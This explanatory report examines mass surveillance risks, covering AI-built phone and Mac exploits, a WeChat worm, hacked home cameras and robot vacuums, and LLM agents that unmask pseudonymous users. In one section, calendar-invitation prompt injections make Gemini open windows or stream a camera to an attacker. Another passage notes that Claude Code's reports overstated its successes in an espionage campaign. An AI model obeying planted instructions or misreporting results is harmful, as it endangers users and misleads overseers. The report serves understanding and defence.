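The calculation assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently, but real ones often don't. Someone with an old Android phone may lack current fixes, memory tagging and Advanced Protection, so an attacker's different methods will often work on the same people. Layered defenses therefore protect people with the oldest phones least. These defenses also give much less protection against a hijacked update from Apple or Google.

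### Data that people and companies hand over lawfully

An iPhone 17 with every update installed and Lockdown Mode switched on still reveals its rough location to the mobile network. If its owner lets a weather app use their location, the app can pass that location to a data broker. Neither involves breaking into the phone, so there is no flaw for Apple to fix.

Encryption can limit what data a company can hand over, but people often have to turn it on. Apple offers an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. Without it, a backup can expose messages that were end-to-end encrypted when sent. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK in February 2025, after the British government demanded access to encrypted data.

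Notifications create records outside the phone because apps usually send them through Apple's or Google's servers. These records can show which app contacted a phone and when. In December 2023, US senator Ron Wyden revealed that governments had been demanding notification data from both companies.

Other people can also give away someone's information. A man who refuses every app permission may still have his name, number and birthday in a friend's contact list. If the friend lets an app upload the list, the app's maker gets his details without access to his phone.

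## How far AI makes break-ins cheaper

An exploit chain costs millions of dollars largely because few people can build one and the work is slow. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits. Their report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), found that experts took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. If AI can do much of this work, attackers may be able to afford far more exploits.

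Besides building an exploit, an attacker has to find the flaw it uses, get it to the victim's phone, avoid attention and run the servers that receive the stolen data. During 2026, AI made finding flaws and building exploits much cheaper, but there is less evidence that it has made the other tasks cheaper.

### Five days for a Mac exploit

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It wanted to give them a head start in securing their systems, according to TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'*. Calif, a security firm in the group, used the model to attack a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and a kind of memory protection that Apple had spent five years developing and also uses in the iPhone 17. The team found two flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, which 9to5Mac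 counts as five days.

Calif's exploit gave an ordinary user account already on the Mac control of the whole machine. A spy in another country would first need some other way to run code on the Mac. On a phone, the spy would have to combine the equivalent exploit with others.

Human experts guided the work. Calif says Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they were of known types, but that getting past such a new protection was hard for the model alone. A novice with the same model might not have managed it.

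Apple's own attackers had failed to rebuild any old exploit chain to get past this protection. Calif got past it using new flaws, and AI can help find more of those. The protection is meant to make attacks more expensive, and Calif points out that nobody expected it to be unbreakable. AI makes those attacks cheaper again.

### The same flaws with an open-weight model

Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos Preview because the model runs on computers the company controls, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it.

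In July Calif challenged other researchers to build their own exploit from the flaws it had used. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt by an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agent worked for 43 hours over five days. It changed data in the kernel and read parts of it, but did not gain full control of the machine. Suiche left the technical decisions to the agent and acted as a reviewer, for example by telling it that it had reached a dead end.

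K3 didn't get as far as Calif had with Mythos Preview, even though it started from flaws that Calif had already found. But K3 worked without Calif's experts and mostly on a virtual Mac, where one step was harder than on a real one. The agent wrote the account of this attempt itself and concluded that it needed luck, or another leak of information from the Mac, more than new ideas.

The attempt was probably cheap. The agent used an estimated 8.8 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would cost less than $90 even at $10 per million. It also noted that K3 does not refuse security work, while the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have stopped the project early.

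Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. If that gap applies to restricted models too, people could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

The Next Web reported in October that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, but this lowered the score only modestly, from 90.5 per cent, and anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

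### The iPhone demonstrations

On 16 October 2026, at the Hexacon security conference in Paris, Calif showed that it could also break into the newest iPhones. Calif published four videos in *iPhone* (2026) and promises to release the details later. According to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, the videos show that a PDF sent through iMessage or Signal can infect an iPhone running iOS 27.0.1, then the current version. Calif calls the Signal attack "1-click", meaning the victim has to tap something.

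Unlike the Mac exploit, this was a full chain, and it worked on an iPhone 18 Pro. WinFuture reports that AI models, some from Anthropic, helped the team take Apple's software apart and find flaws in it. Calif did not name the models, and nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the work the models did. There was no sign that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack.

iTnews reported that Apple responded with an update. According to Rechsteiner, Calif said that iOS 27.2, released about ten days after the demonstration, should close most of the flaws.

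On 3 November Calif published a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. The phone's owner accepts a PDF through AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and a Calif animation soon appears on screen. The owner then installs iOS 27.2, but the animation returns as soon as the phone asks for its passcode. *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* (Adorno, 2026) calls this the first confirmation that the mode "can be fooled". Stefan Esser, a researcher at Calif, has said that the October attack also worked in Lockdown Mode, though the videos did not show it.

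The November attack would be hard to use on strangers. An iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from contacts unless the owner changes a setting, which switches back after ten minutes. A stranger must also enter a six-digit code that the owner provides, according to MacTechNews' *Apples Lockdown-Modus geknackt*. Someone who can get close to a politician might manage this, but the method would not work on a million people.

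Esser also argues that Lockdown Mode can only switch off features, tighten protections or turn a zero-click attack into one that needs a click. Requiring a click may make little difference when there is a single target, but it matters much more in a mass attack because the attacker then needs every victim to make a mistake.

As of 12 November, Apple had not fixed the flaw that let the attack survive the update. Rechsteiner reports that Calif had not yet sent Apple the technical details, although MacTechNews says the firm had submitted a bug report. It was unclear whether the attack would work on a phone that was already running iOS 27.2.

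Nobody has documented what part AI played in the Lockdown Mode attack, but Calif uses AI to look for flaws. Rechsteiner describes a talk in which the team said it had access to an unreleased OpenAI cybersecurity model. The team said the model could help produce, within a few hours, attacks that need at most one click from the victim.

### A worm that spreads through phone calls

Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. It calls someone on WeChat, the messaging app that almost everyone in China uses, and takes over their account while the phone is still ringing. It then calls that person's friends from the hijacked account. Because victims don't have to do anything, the worm can spread faster than an attack that waits for each of them to accept a file.

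AI found the flaw in July 2026. The team built the first exploit in about two days and the worm in another week. The worm worked on iPhones and Android phones in a demonstration with three phones. According to Calif, a worm like this used to take a larger team months, and AI can now do most of the work. The humans decided what to target and how to test safely.

The caller has to be one of the victim's WeChat contacts. This is only a small obstacle for a worm, since each account it takes over comes with a new list of contacts. If every hijacked account led to three more, the worm would take over more than a billion accounts in the 19th round of calls (3¹⁹ is about 1.16 billion). Real growth would be slower because friends share many contacts and some phones would be switched off.

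The worm could read a victim's WeChat messages and send new ones, but an attacker would need further exploits to control the phone itself. The worm is still a more direct threat to a whole population than the iPhone attacks, because it combines a cheap exploit with a way to deliver it.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, has fixed the flaw and has no reason to think that anyone was affected, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*. Calif reported the flaw on 24 July and confirmed on 28 August that Tencent had blocked the exploit on its servers, which protected every user, including those who had not updated the app. A real worm could have done a lot of damage in those five weeks, although Tencent would presumably have acted faster in an emergency.

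### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from studying the targets to sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

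PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some security experts doubted the 80 to 90 per cent figure. One of them, Dan Tentler, did not believe that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. The results of 2026 make the figure easier to believe. But it describes a share of the work, and people still made the main decisions, such as when to move from studying a target to attacking it. The model's reports also overstated its successes, sometimes listing passwords that did not work.

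The hackers were caught because they were using Anthropic's service, and the company noticed the activity, investigated it and banned the accounts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids that risk but has to use a weaker model.

Criminals have also used AI to build a zero-day exploit. Google reported the first confirmed case in May 2026. The exploit targeted a flaw that let intruders skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably disrupted the plan. Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* adds that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia were using AI to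 look for vulnerabilities.

IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) cites Google's report as evidence that AI speeds up existing methods without creating new ones. Faster attacks could still do a lot of harm, because existing methods already work on many phones.

### Government and laboratory tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to carry out that attack.

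Anthropic tested how well its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, released two months later, succeeded 181 times.

Models have had similar success outside such tests. In spring 2026 Calif reported that Claude had found a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, and written an exploit that took control of the system over a network. Calif believes this was the first time an AI had done both.

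These tests leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. Nobody was defending the institute's simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic's Firefox test did not include the browser's sandbox. So the results are better evidence that AI can find and use flaws than that it can stay hidden. They are also several months old, and newer models are probably more capable.

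### What a cheaper exploit would change

In the earlier example, the attacker infected 100 phones a day and reached about 13,000 before defenders stopped the attack. If the exploit chain cost $5 million, that would be about $385 per phone. If AI cut the cost to $50,000, it would be less than $4 per phone.

Cheap exploits are more useful to criminals than to a government that wants to spy on everyone. Many thieves would pay $4 to get into someone's phone. But a government that wanted to infect 50 million phones at this pace would need more than 3,800 exploit chains, one after another, which would take centuries. To cover a population, it would have to infect phones much faster, as a worm could.

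Even with cheaper exploits, an attacker has to buy adverts, break into websites or find some other way to reach people. AI can write convincing messages and set up fake websites, so it should lower some of these costs, but the attacker still has to pay for servers and collect the data.

Staying hidden may be the hardest part of a break-in to automate. Spyware delivered by an AI-built exploit would have left the same traces in Al Jazeera's network logs, and defenders can also use AI to search such logs.

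### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The case that AI favours attackers starts from the slow delivery of fixes, which gives attackers time to work out each flaw from its published fix. Attackers can now do this quickly with AI. On 6 August 2026, Apple released an emergency fix for Screen Sharing, which lets people control a Mac from another computer. *Password Fiction* (Esser, 2026) reports that Calif's team used AI to study that fix and an earlier one, and built working exploits for both flaws in about four hours.

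The exploits worked only on Macs that had Screen Sharing turned on and had missed the updates. One researcher's scan had found about 40,000 Macs with Screen Sharing reachable from the internet. That is a small share of all Macs, but attackers could apply the same method to fixes for phones.

Building an exploit in four hours lets an attacker reach more phones before they are fixed. As a simple model, suppose that every two weeks, half of the phones still without a fix install it. An attacker who takes four weeks to build an exploit will find a quarter of the phones still vulnerable, while one who takes four hours will find 99 per cent.

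AI could also make old exploits work on more devices. Calif lists an April 2026 project in which Claude helped a researcher adapt an iPhone browser exploit to a Mac and wrote its own variant. If AI can adapt exploits as well across different Android phones, the variety of those phones will protect their owners less than it has so far.

The opposing argument is that phone and software makers can use the same models to remove flaws before attackers find them. Calif supports this view in its account of the WeChat worm, arguing that the flaws already exist and that AI gives defenders the advantage because they outnumber attackers.

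Restricted access is meant to give defenders that head start. Apple is one of the companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Mozilla used the model early, and a single Firefox release in April 2026 included fixes for 271 flaws the model had found. But finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed.

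Apple's own updates contain more fixes than they did a year ago:

| Update | Released | Flaws fixed | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.2 | December 2025 | 25 | AppleInsider |
| iOS 26.3 | February 2026 | 41 | Cybersecurity Help |
| iOS 26.6 | July 2026 | 87 | S-MAX |

The counts come from AppleInsider, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026021194* (2026) and S-MAX's *AppleがiPhoneやiPadなど向け最新プラットフォーム「iOS 26.6」と「iPadOS 26.6」を提供開始*. These sources may count flaws differently, and three updates are too few to establish a trend. The increase is consistent with defenders running out of flaws to find, but it could also occur if there were far more flaws than anyone thought. A later fall in the number of new flaws found, while people were searching just as hard, would be stronger evidence that defenders are running out.

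If the stock of flaws shrank, attackers would lose many of their exploit chains, because a chain stops working when any one of its flaws is fixed. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile's flaws each year. At that rate, a chain of four flaws has a 79 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.943⁴). If defenders using AI found half of all flaws each year, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent. Nobody has measured the present rate of discovery.

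The Screen Sharing case gives some support to both sides. A researcher had found one of the two flaws and kept it secret from Apple. Apple removed it anyway in July, in an update that also fixed flaws other people had reported, some with the help of AI. But a second serious flaw in the same part of the software remained until the emergency fix ten days later.

Attackers were still finding usable flaws during 2026. S-MAX reports that Apple knew of possible attacks using some of the flaws it fixed in July. In September, Calif analysed another iPhone flaw that attackers were already using, possibly through WhatsApp and without the victim clicking anything. Google has not yet published its count of zero-days used in 2026, so we can't say whether the total has risen or fallen since 2025.

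Old flaws have done more damage to ordinary phone owners. IBTimes UK's *Apple iPhone Spyware Warning* estimates that the Coruna kit infected at least 42,000 devices, well above the earlier estimate in the thousands. TidBITS (2026) called the arrival of Coruna and DarkSword within weeks of each other a "troubling shift", because people had thought of such exploits as rare tools for selected targets. Criminals can already get exploits from leaked kits, and AI could also let them build new ones from each round of fixes.

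Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI therefore depends largely on how quickly fixes reach people. Tencent could protect every WeChat user with a fix on its own servers, which favours the defender. With iPhones, attackers may have an exploit ready weeks before some owners install the fix. Android fixes are slower still. Shehada and Qian found that kernel fixes took a median of 181 days to reach recent Pixel phones, about as long as the six or seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. A defender could find a flaw with the best closed model and still not deliver the fix before attackers can find the same flaw with a downloadable model.

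People whose Android phones no longer get security updates could become less safe as Google uses AI to find and fix flaws, because attackers can learn where to look from each published fix.

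## Cameras, speakers and AI assistants in the home

Many home devices get security fixes even later than Android phones, and some never get any. Apple and Google make the systems that run almost all smartphones, but hundreds of companies make cameras, televisions and other connected home products. Some sell a cheap camera, support it for two or three years and then move on to another model, while the buyer keeps the old one on the wall for ten years. Most of these devices have no screen to show a warning, and some still use a password that the factory set on every unit.

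As with Android phones, the variety gives some protection against exploits. But an attacker who can guess a password doesn't need an exploit.

Most home devices also depend on their maker's servers. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so a doorbell camera sends its video to the maker's servers and the owner's phone collects it from there. A fault in those servers can expose every customer at once, including those with good passwords.

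### What home devices sense, send and do

Models differ, but the table describes typical ones.

| Device | What it can sense | What it usually sends out | What it can physically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or video doorbell | Pictures and often sound | Clips when something moves, and live video on request | Sound an alarm or play a voice; some can turn |
| Smart speaker | Speech and other sounds in the room | Recordings of what people say after the wake word | Play sound and operate other devices linked to it |
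| Television or TV box | What is on the screen, and on some models speech | Often a record of what people watch | Very little |
| Router | Which devices are at home and which internet services they contact | Status reports to its maker or the internet provider | Nothing, though it can cut off or redirect connections |
| Robot vacuum | The floor plan, and on some models pictures and sound | Cleaning status and often maps; video on request | Drive around the house |
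| Smart lock | When the door opens, and often whose code opened it | A log of openings | Unlock the door |

Some of this collection is already mass surveillance, and it doesn't require hacking. Many televisions regularly sample the picture and send a digital fingerprint of it to a company that identifies the programme. In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle a case in which US officials accused it of collecting viewing data from 11 million televisions without their owners' consent.

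A smart speaker listens all the time for its wake word, but it normally does this on the device and sends nothing until it detects the word or something that sounds like it. Owners have limited control over what then happens to their recordings. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers avoid sending their voice recordings to the company.

### Devices hijacked for their connections

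The largest known break-ins to home devices had little to do with spying. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers and tried about 60 common factory logins on each. It then used every device it took over to search for more. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

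A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Mirai's operators used theirs to flood websites with traffic until they stopped working. An October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach for hours. The operators controlled many cameras, but there is no evidence that they looked through them.

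The BadBox 2.0 network is far larger, with more than 10 million devices by Google's estimate. HUMAN Security, the firm that exposed it, had counted more than a million and saw traffic from 222 countries and territories. The infected products include TV boxes, tablets and projectors, and EFF also lists digital picture frames and car entertainment systems.

BadBox's operators committed advertising fraud and also turned people's internet connections into residential proxies, which pass a stranger's traffic through someone's home so that it appears to come from that household. The FBI (2026) warned that this can make the owner look responsible for someone else's crime. HUMAN Security says such proxies also make it easier to commit crimes such as stealing accounts and one-time login codes.

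None of these accounts describes anyone using BadBox to watch people at home, and most TV boxes have no camera. But a spy could use the same hijacked home internet connections to disguise an operation against other people, so they are more relevant to evading detection than to learning about people.

### The South Korean cameras

In November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people for hacking about 120,000 cameras in homes, businesses and other places. The hackers watched through the home cameras they broke into. Many owners had bought the cameras to keep an eye on children or pets.

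The four suspects worked separately. According to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025), one hacked about 63,000 cameras, another 70,000, a third 15,000 and the fourth 136. These add up to about 148,000, more than the 120,000 in the headline, so some of the suspects probably hacked the same cameras.

Two of the suspects edited the footage into 1,193 sexually exploitative videos and sold them through a foreign website. Their videos made up about 62 per cent of that site's uploads in a year. The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025) reports that one of them earned about $12,000 and the other twice as much. That is roughly 30 cents per hacked camera, far too little to pay for an exploit chain. The suspects didn't need one because the cameras had passwords such as repeated characters or sequential numbers.

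The suspects made about one video for every hundred cameras. Most home camera footage is of no interest to criminals, so somebody has to search for the part that is. The number of people the suspects filmed is unknown. When the police announced the arrests, they had notified people at 58 locations. Apple can warn iPhone owners that spyware may have targeted their phones, but the owner of a cheap camera may never get a warning.

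The Star reports that Iran-backed groups have also tried to spy on Israel through private security cameras, and that Israeli officials told residents to change their passwords and install updates in response.

### One fault in DJI's cloud

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, gained access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He wanted to steer his new Romo, a vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI, with a video game controller, and he used Anthropic's Claude Code to work out how its app communicated with DJI's servers. The servers checked that he was a real customer but not which vacuum was his, so a good password would not have protected the other owners.

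Azdoufal demonstrated this to a journalist, who described it in The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had collected more than 100,000 messages from DJI devices. When the journalist gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum in another country, he could see that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left, and he soon had an accurate floor plan of the home.

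Azdoufal said he had also been able to see and hear through the vacuums, and had tested this with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked him from other people's cameras and microphones. DJI told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI said in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. Outsiders can't check this without DJI's server records.

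The vacuums encrypted what they sent to DJI, but that only protected the data on its way to the server. Azdoufal got the data from the server itself. End-to-end encryption between each vacuum and its owner's phone would have kept the video unreadable even after DJI's mistake.

DJI's central servers also made the flaw quick to fix. The company says it found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two updates, on 8 and 10 February, which required nothing from customers. The first update missed some servers. DJI told The Verge that it had solved the problem, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting to him. DroneXL (2026) reported that at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February.

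Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that AI programming tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit such flaws. Azdoufal was a software engineer, so his case doesn't show what a beginner could do, but he was not a security specialist and was not looking for a flaw.

Other vacuums have had similar problems. The Verge reports that in 2024 hackers took over vacuums made by Ecovacs, another Chinese company, and used them to chase pets and shout racist insults at people. In 2025 South Korean agencies tested six models and found that hackers could watch live video from one made by Dreame and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes a flaw in the Wi-Fi link between a vacuum and its base station. An attacker would generally have to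 be nearby to use it, so it exposes far fewer homes at a time.

Storing home recordings in a company's cloud can also expose people to the company's staff. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, of letting every employee and contractor see customers' private videos. The commission said one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Owners also can't always tell what a company has kept. Popular Science mentions an abduction case in early 2026 in which Google recovered footage from a Nest doorbell after earlier indications that it was gone.

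### Assistants that already have permission

With a user's permission, an AI assistant such as Google's Gemini can read their email and calendar and operate devices in their home. An attacker who can influence the assistant may not have to break into those accounts or devices.

One way to do this is prompt injection, planting text where an AI assistant will read it so that the assistant follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is reading, such as an email, as one text, and can follow a stranger's instructions as if they came from the user.

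Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested whether a calendar invitation could make Gemini control devices in a home. They sent an invitation with instructions in its title, which Gemini read when the user asked about the week's events. When the user then thanked Gemini, it opened the windows of the flat. Other invitations made it switch on the boiler or the lights.

The team also used Gemini to spy on users. On an Android phone, one invitation made Gemini open the video-calling app Zoom and stream video from the user's camera to the attacker. Other invitations made it send the titles of the user's meetings to an outside website or reveal the phone's approximate location.

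The attacks required little skill or equipment, but they did depend on several conditions:

- The attacker had to know the victim's email address.
- The victim had to ask Gemini a routine question and then reply to its answer.
- For the home attacks, the victim needed windows, a boiler or lights that Gemini could operate.
- Starting other apps worked only on Android.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so they knew which devices were connected. An attacker who sent the same invitation to a million strangers would have to guess which devices they had. Many would have smart lights, but very few motorised windows. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks such attacks into stages, notes that the Zoom attack included no reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker finds out what a victim has.

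Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025 and gave it time to respond before they published in August. Google made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, including controlling devices. It also improved how Gemini removes suspicious links and added software that tries to recognise planted instructions. Google described the attacks as theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them working on the public version of Gemini.

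The team estimated that a full set of its proposed defences would reduce the most serious risks from critical to medium. This estimate was not based on testing the defences Google introduced. In January 2026 the security firm Miggo reported that a calendar invitation could still make Gemini reveal details of private meetings, and Google also fixed that flaw. A month earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from other text.

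Asking the user to confirm is the more reliable protection because it works even when the software fails to recognise an attack. But it depends on the user reading each request, and someone who approves twenty a day may stop reading them and approve an attacker's request to unlock the front door.

An attack on a whole population would have to reach people without sending each of them an invitation. Nassi and colleagues describe two ways this might happen, neither of which they demonstrated. An attacker could put instructions in a public listing for a fake restaurant, which an assistant might read when its user looks for dinner nearby. Or the attacker could target assistants that summarise incoming messages without the user asking. Both attacks would be hard to hide, because the company that runs the assistant could notice the same strange text in thousands of conversations and block it for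 all users.

### What a household can do

A unique password would have kept Mirai and the South Korean hackers out of most of the devices they took over. It doesn't protect against a TV box that arrives with malware installed, or a server that sends one customer's data to another. The remedy for a suspect TV box is to unplug it or not buy it.

Many routers let a household put its smart devices on a separate network, which makes it harder for someone who hijacks a television to reach the family laptop. But a separate network doesn't stop a camera from sending video to whoever controls it.

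Some devices process data at home instead of sending it to the company's cloud. A camera can recognise a person at the door and store the clip on a memory card in the house, where a fault in the maker's servers cannot expose it. The owner usually loses some convenience, such as being able to watch from the office. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists a mode that keeps the Romo's video and maps off the internet, but marks it as "coming soon".

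A physical barrier is simpler and often stronger. On many smart speakers, the mute button electrically disconnects the microphones, so an attacker who controlled all the speaker's software still couldn't switch them on. A shutter over a camera gives similar protection. But people tend to leave the microphones on and the cameras uncovered, because a muted speaker can't respond to voice commands and a covered camera can't monitor the house.

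### Product-security law

Governments have started to put more of this work on manufacturers. Since 29 April 2024, UK law has banned makers of connected consumer products from giving every unit the same password. Makers must also provide a way to report security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates, and buyers can still choose weak passwords. South Korea's government has considered a stricter rule, under which a home camera would not work until its owner set a complex username and password.

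The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of products. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. The Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and normally fix flaws for at least five years. These duties extend to a manufacturer's own cloud if the product relies on it to work.

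Old devices will remain a problem for years. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that products sold before December 2027 generally fall under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them later. However, the reporting duty covers them even after the maker has stopped supporting them. The maker of an old camera may therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are exploiting it, but not have to repair it.

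Even if the reporting duty had been in force, it might not have applied to the Romo flaw. If DJI is right that almost everyone who used the flaw was a researcher, attackers may not have been exploiting it in the sense the Act requires.

Certificates are limited evidence of security. The Romo met EN 303 645, a European standard for connected home products. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Top tier’ security?* (2025) reports that the makers of the flawed vacuums in the South Korean tests claimed to meet the same standard. An official at one certification body said that the devices met basic European requirements but that the South Korean agency had applied stricter tests.

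### Whether homes are easier to reach than phones

Home devices are easier to compromise in large numbers than phones. The highest published estimate for the Coruna hacking kit is about 42,000 iPhones. Each of the two busiest hackers in South Korea broke into more cameras than that by exploiting weak passwords. The BadBox malware infected more than 200 times as many devices as Coruna.

But attackers have reached the most homes through TV boxes and routers, which reveal the least about the people living there. A hacked TV box can show what its owners watch and a hacked router can show which services they use, but neither can show what happens in the living room. Known break-ins to home cameras have affected far fewer homes. Even the 120,000 cameras hacked in South Korea amount to fewer than one for every 150 households there, and some were in businesses. The speakers most likely to pick up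 private conversations come mainly from Amazon, Google and Apple, which protect their servers much better than the makers of cheap cameras do. There is no public evidence that outsiders have ever listened through those companies' speakers on a mass scale.

A phone is also more useful than a home camera for learning about a particular person. It goes where its owner goes, stores years of messages and usually contains the owner's name. A hijacked camera provides unlabelled video of one room, which may show a tenant, a guest or a child. The attacker still has to identify the people in the video, and one camera can produce hundreds of hours of it a month.

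For some purposes, home devices are better targets than phones. A camera can record people undressed, which is why the South Korean footage sold, and it can show a burglar that everyone is out. A microphone in the kitchen picks up people who have left their phones in another room. Connected locks and boilers also let an attacker control parts of the house, which a phone alone does not. An AI assistant with access to email, a calendar and the front door lock would give an attacker much of what a phone offers as well as control of the home, so it could be more useful to them than any single camera.

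## Turning collected data into knowledge about individuals

An attacker who has collected recordings, messages or location histories still has to work out what they mean and who they are about. Until recently, people had to do this work, so an attacker could analyze data on only a small number of targets.

### Surveillance and spying

Schneier's distinction between surveillance and spying matters because software could sort records of what people do, such as card payments, long before it could understand what they say. Governments can search conversations for particular words, but Schneier considers this crude and easy to evade. For example, a search for "bomb" would find thousands of film reviews but miss two plotters who use "the cake" as a code word.

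A language model can sort conversations by meaning. Schneier's examples include finding out who has discussed a subject in the past month, or whether somebody told a suspect to act. A program could map an organisation by finding a person who gives several people similar instructions, then tracing whom those people pass the instructions to. It could find someone's closest friends by checking whom they tell secrets to.

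Schneier first published this argument as a forecast in December 2023. Researchers have since measured how well AI does one part of the work, identifying who wrote something.

### Naming the people behind accounts

Many people write online under invented names. Identifying one of them used to take a skilled investigator hours, so few people were worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify them instead.

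The team chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Each user had linked to their own LinkedIn page, so the team knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and anything else that would lead straight to the person. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user.

The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, gave wrong names for 25, and declined to guess for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

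Two measures describe a result like this:

- **Recall** is the share of findable people whom the agent correctly names. Here it was 226 out of 338, or 67 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of the agent's guesses that are right. Here it was 226 out of 251, or 90 per cent.

An attacker can usually raise precision at the expense of recall, or recall at the expense of precision. An agent that made only one guess, and got it right, would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.3 per cent. A fraudster might accept many wrong names to get more right ones, but a police force that arrests people needs high precision.

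The agent did worse on Reddit. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72 per cent precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for software engineering career advice, with 90 per cent precision. Many in the career group had written about their work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project that would distinguish them.

### Searching 89,000 accounts for one person

Someone who already knows a person's name may want to find the account they use in secret. An employer might wonder which forum user is the colleague complaining about the company. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their method has four steps:

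1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. Software compares the summaries with the LinkedIn profile and picks out the 100 most similar accounts.
3. A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger model checks that choice.
4. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards any match below a chosen level.

At a threshold where 99 per cent of matches were right, the method found 45.1 per cent of the people, or about 445. An older technique, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent, or one person. Comparing summaries alone found 4.4 per cent, so most of the improvement came from models reasoning about the most likely candidates.

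The jump from 0.1 to 45.1 per cent partly reflects the older technique's design: it was built for tables of film ratings and works badly on forum posts, which aren't in tables. The result is stronger evidence that AI can use material that was previously useless for automatic matching than it is evidence that AI is 450 times better at matching in general.

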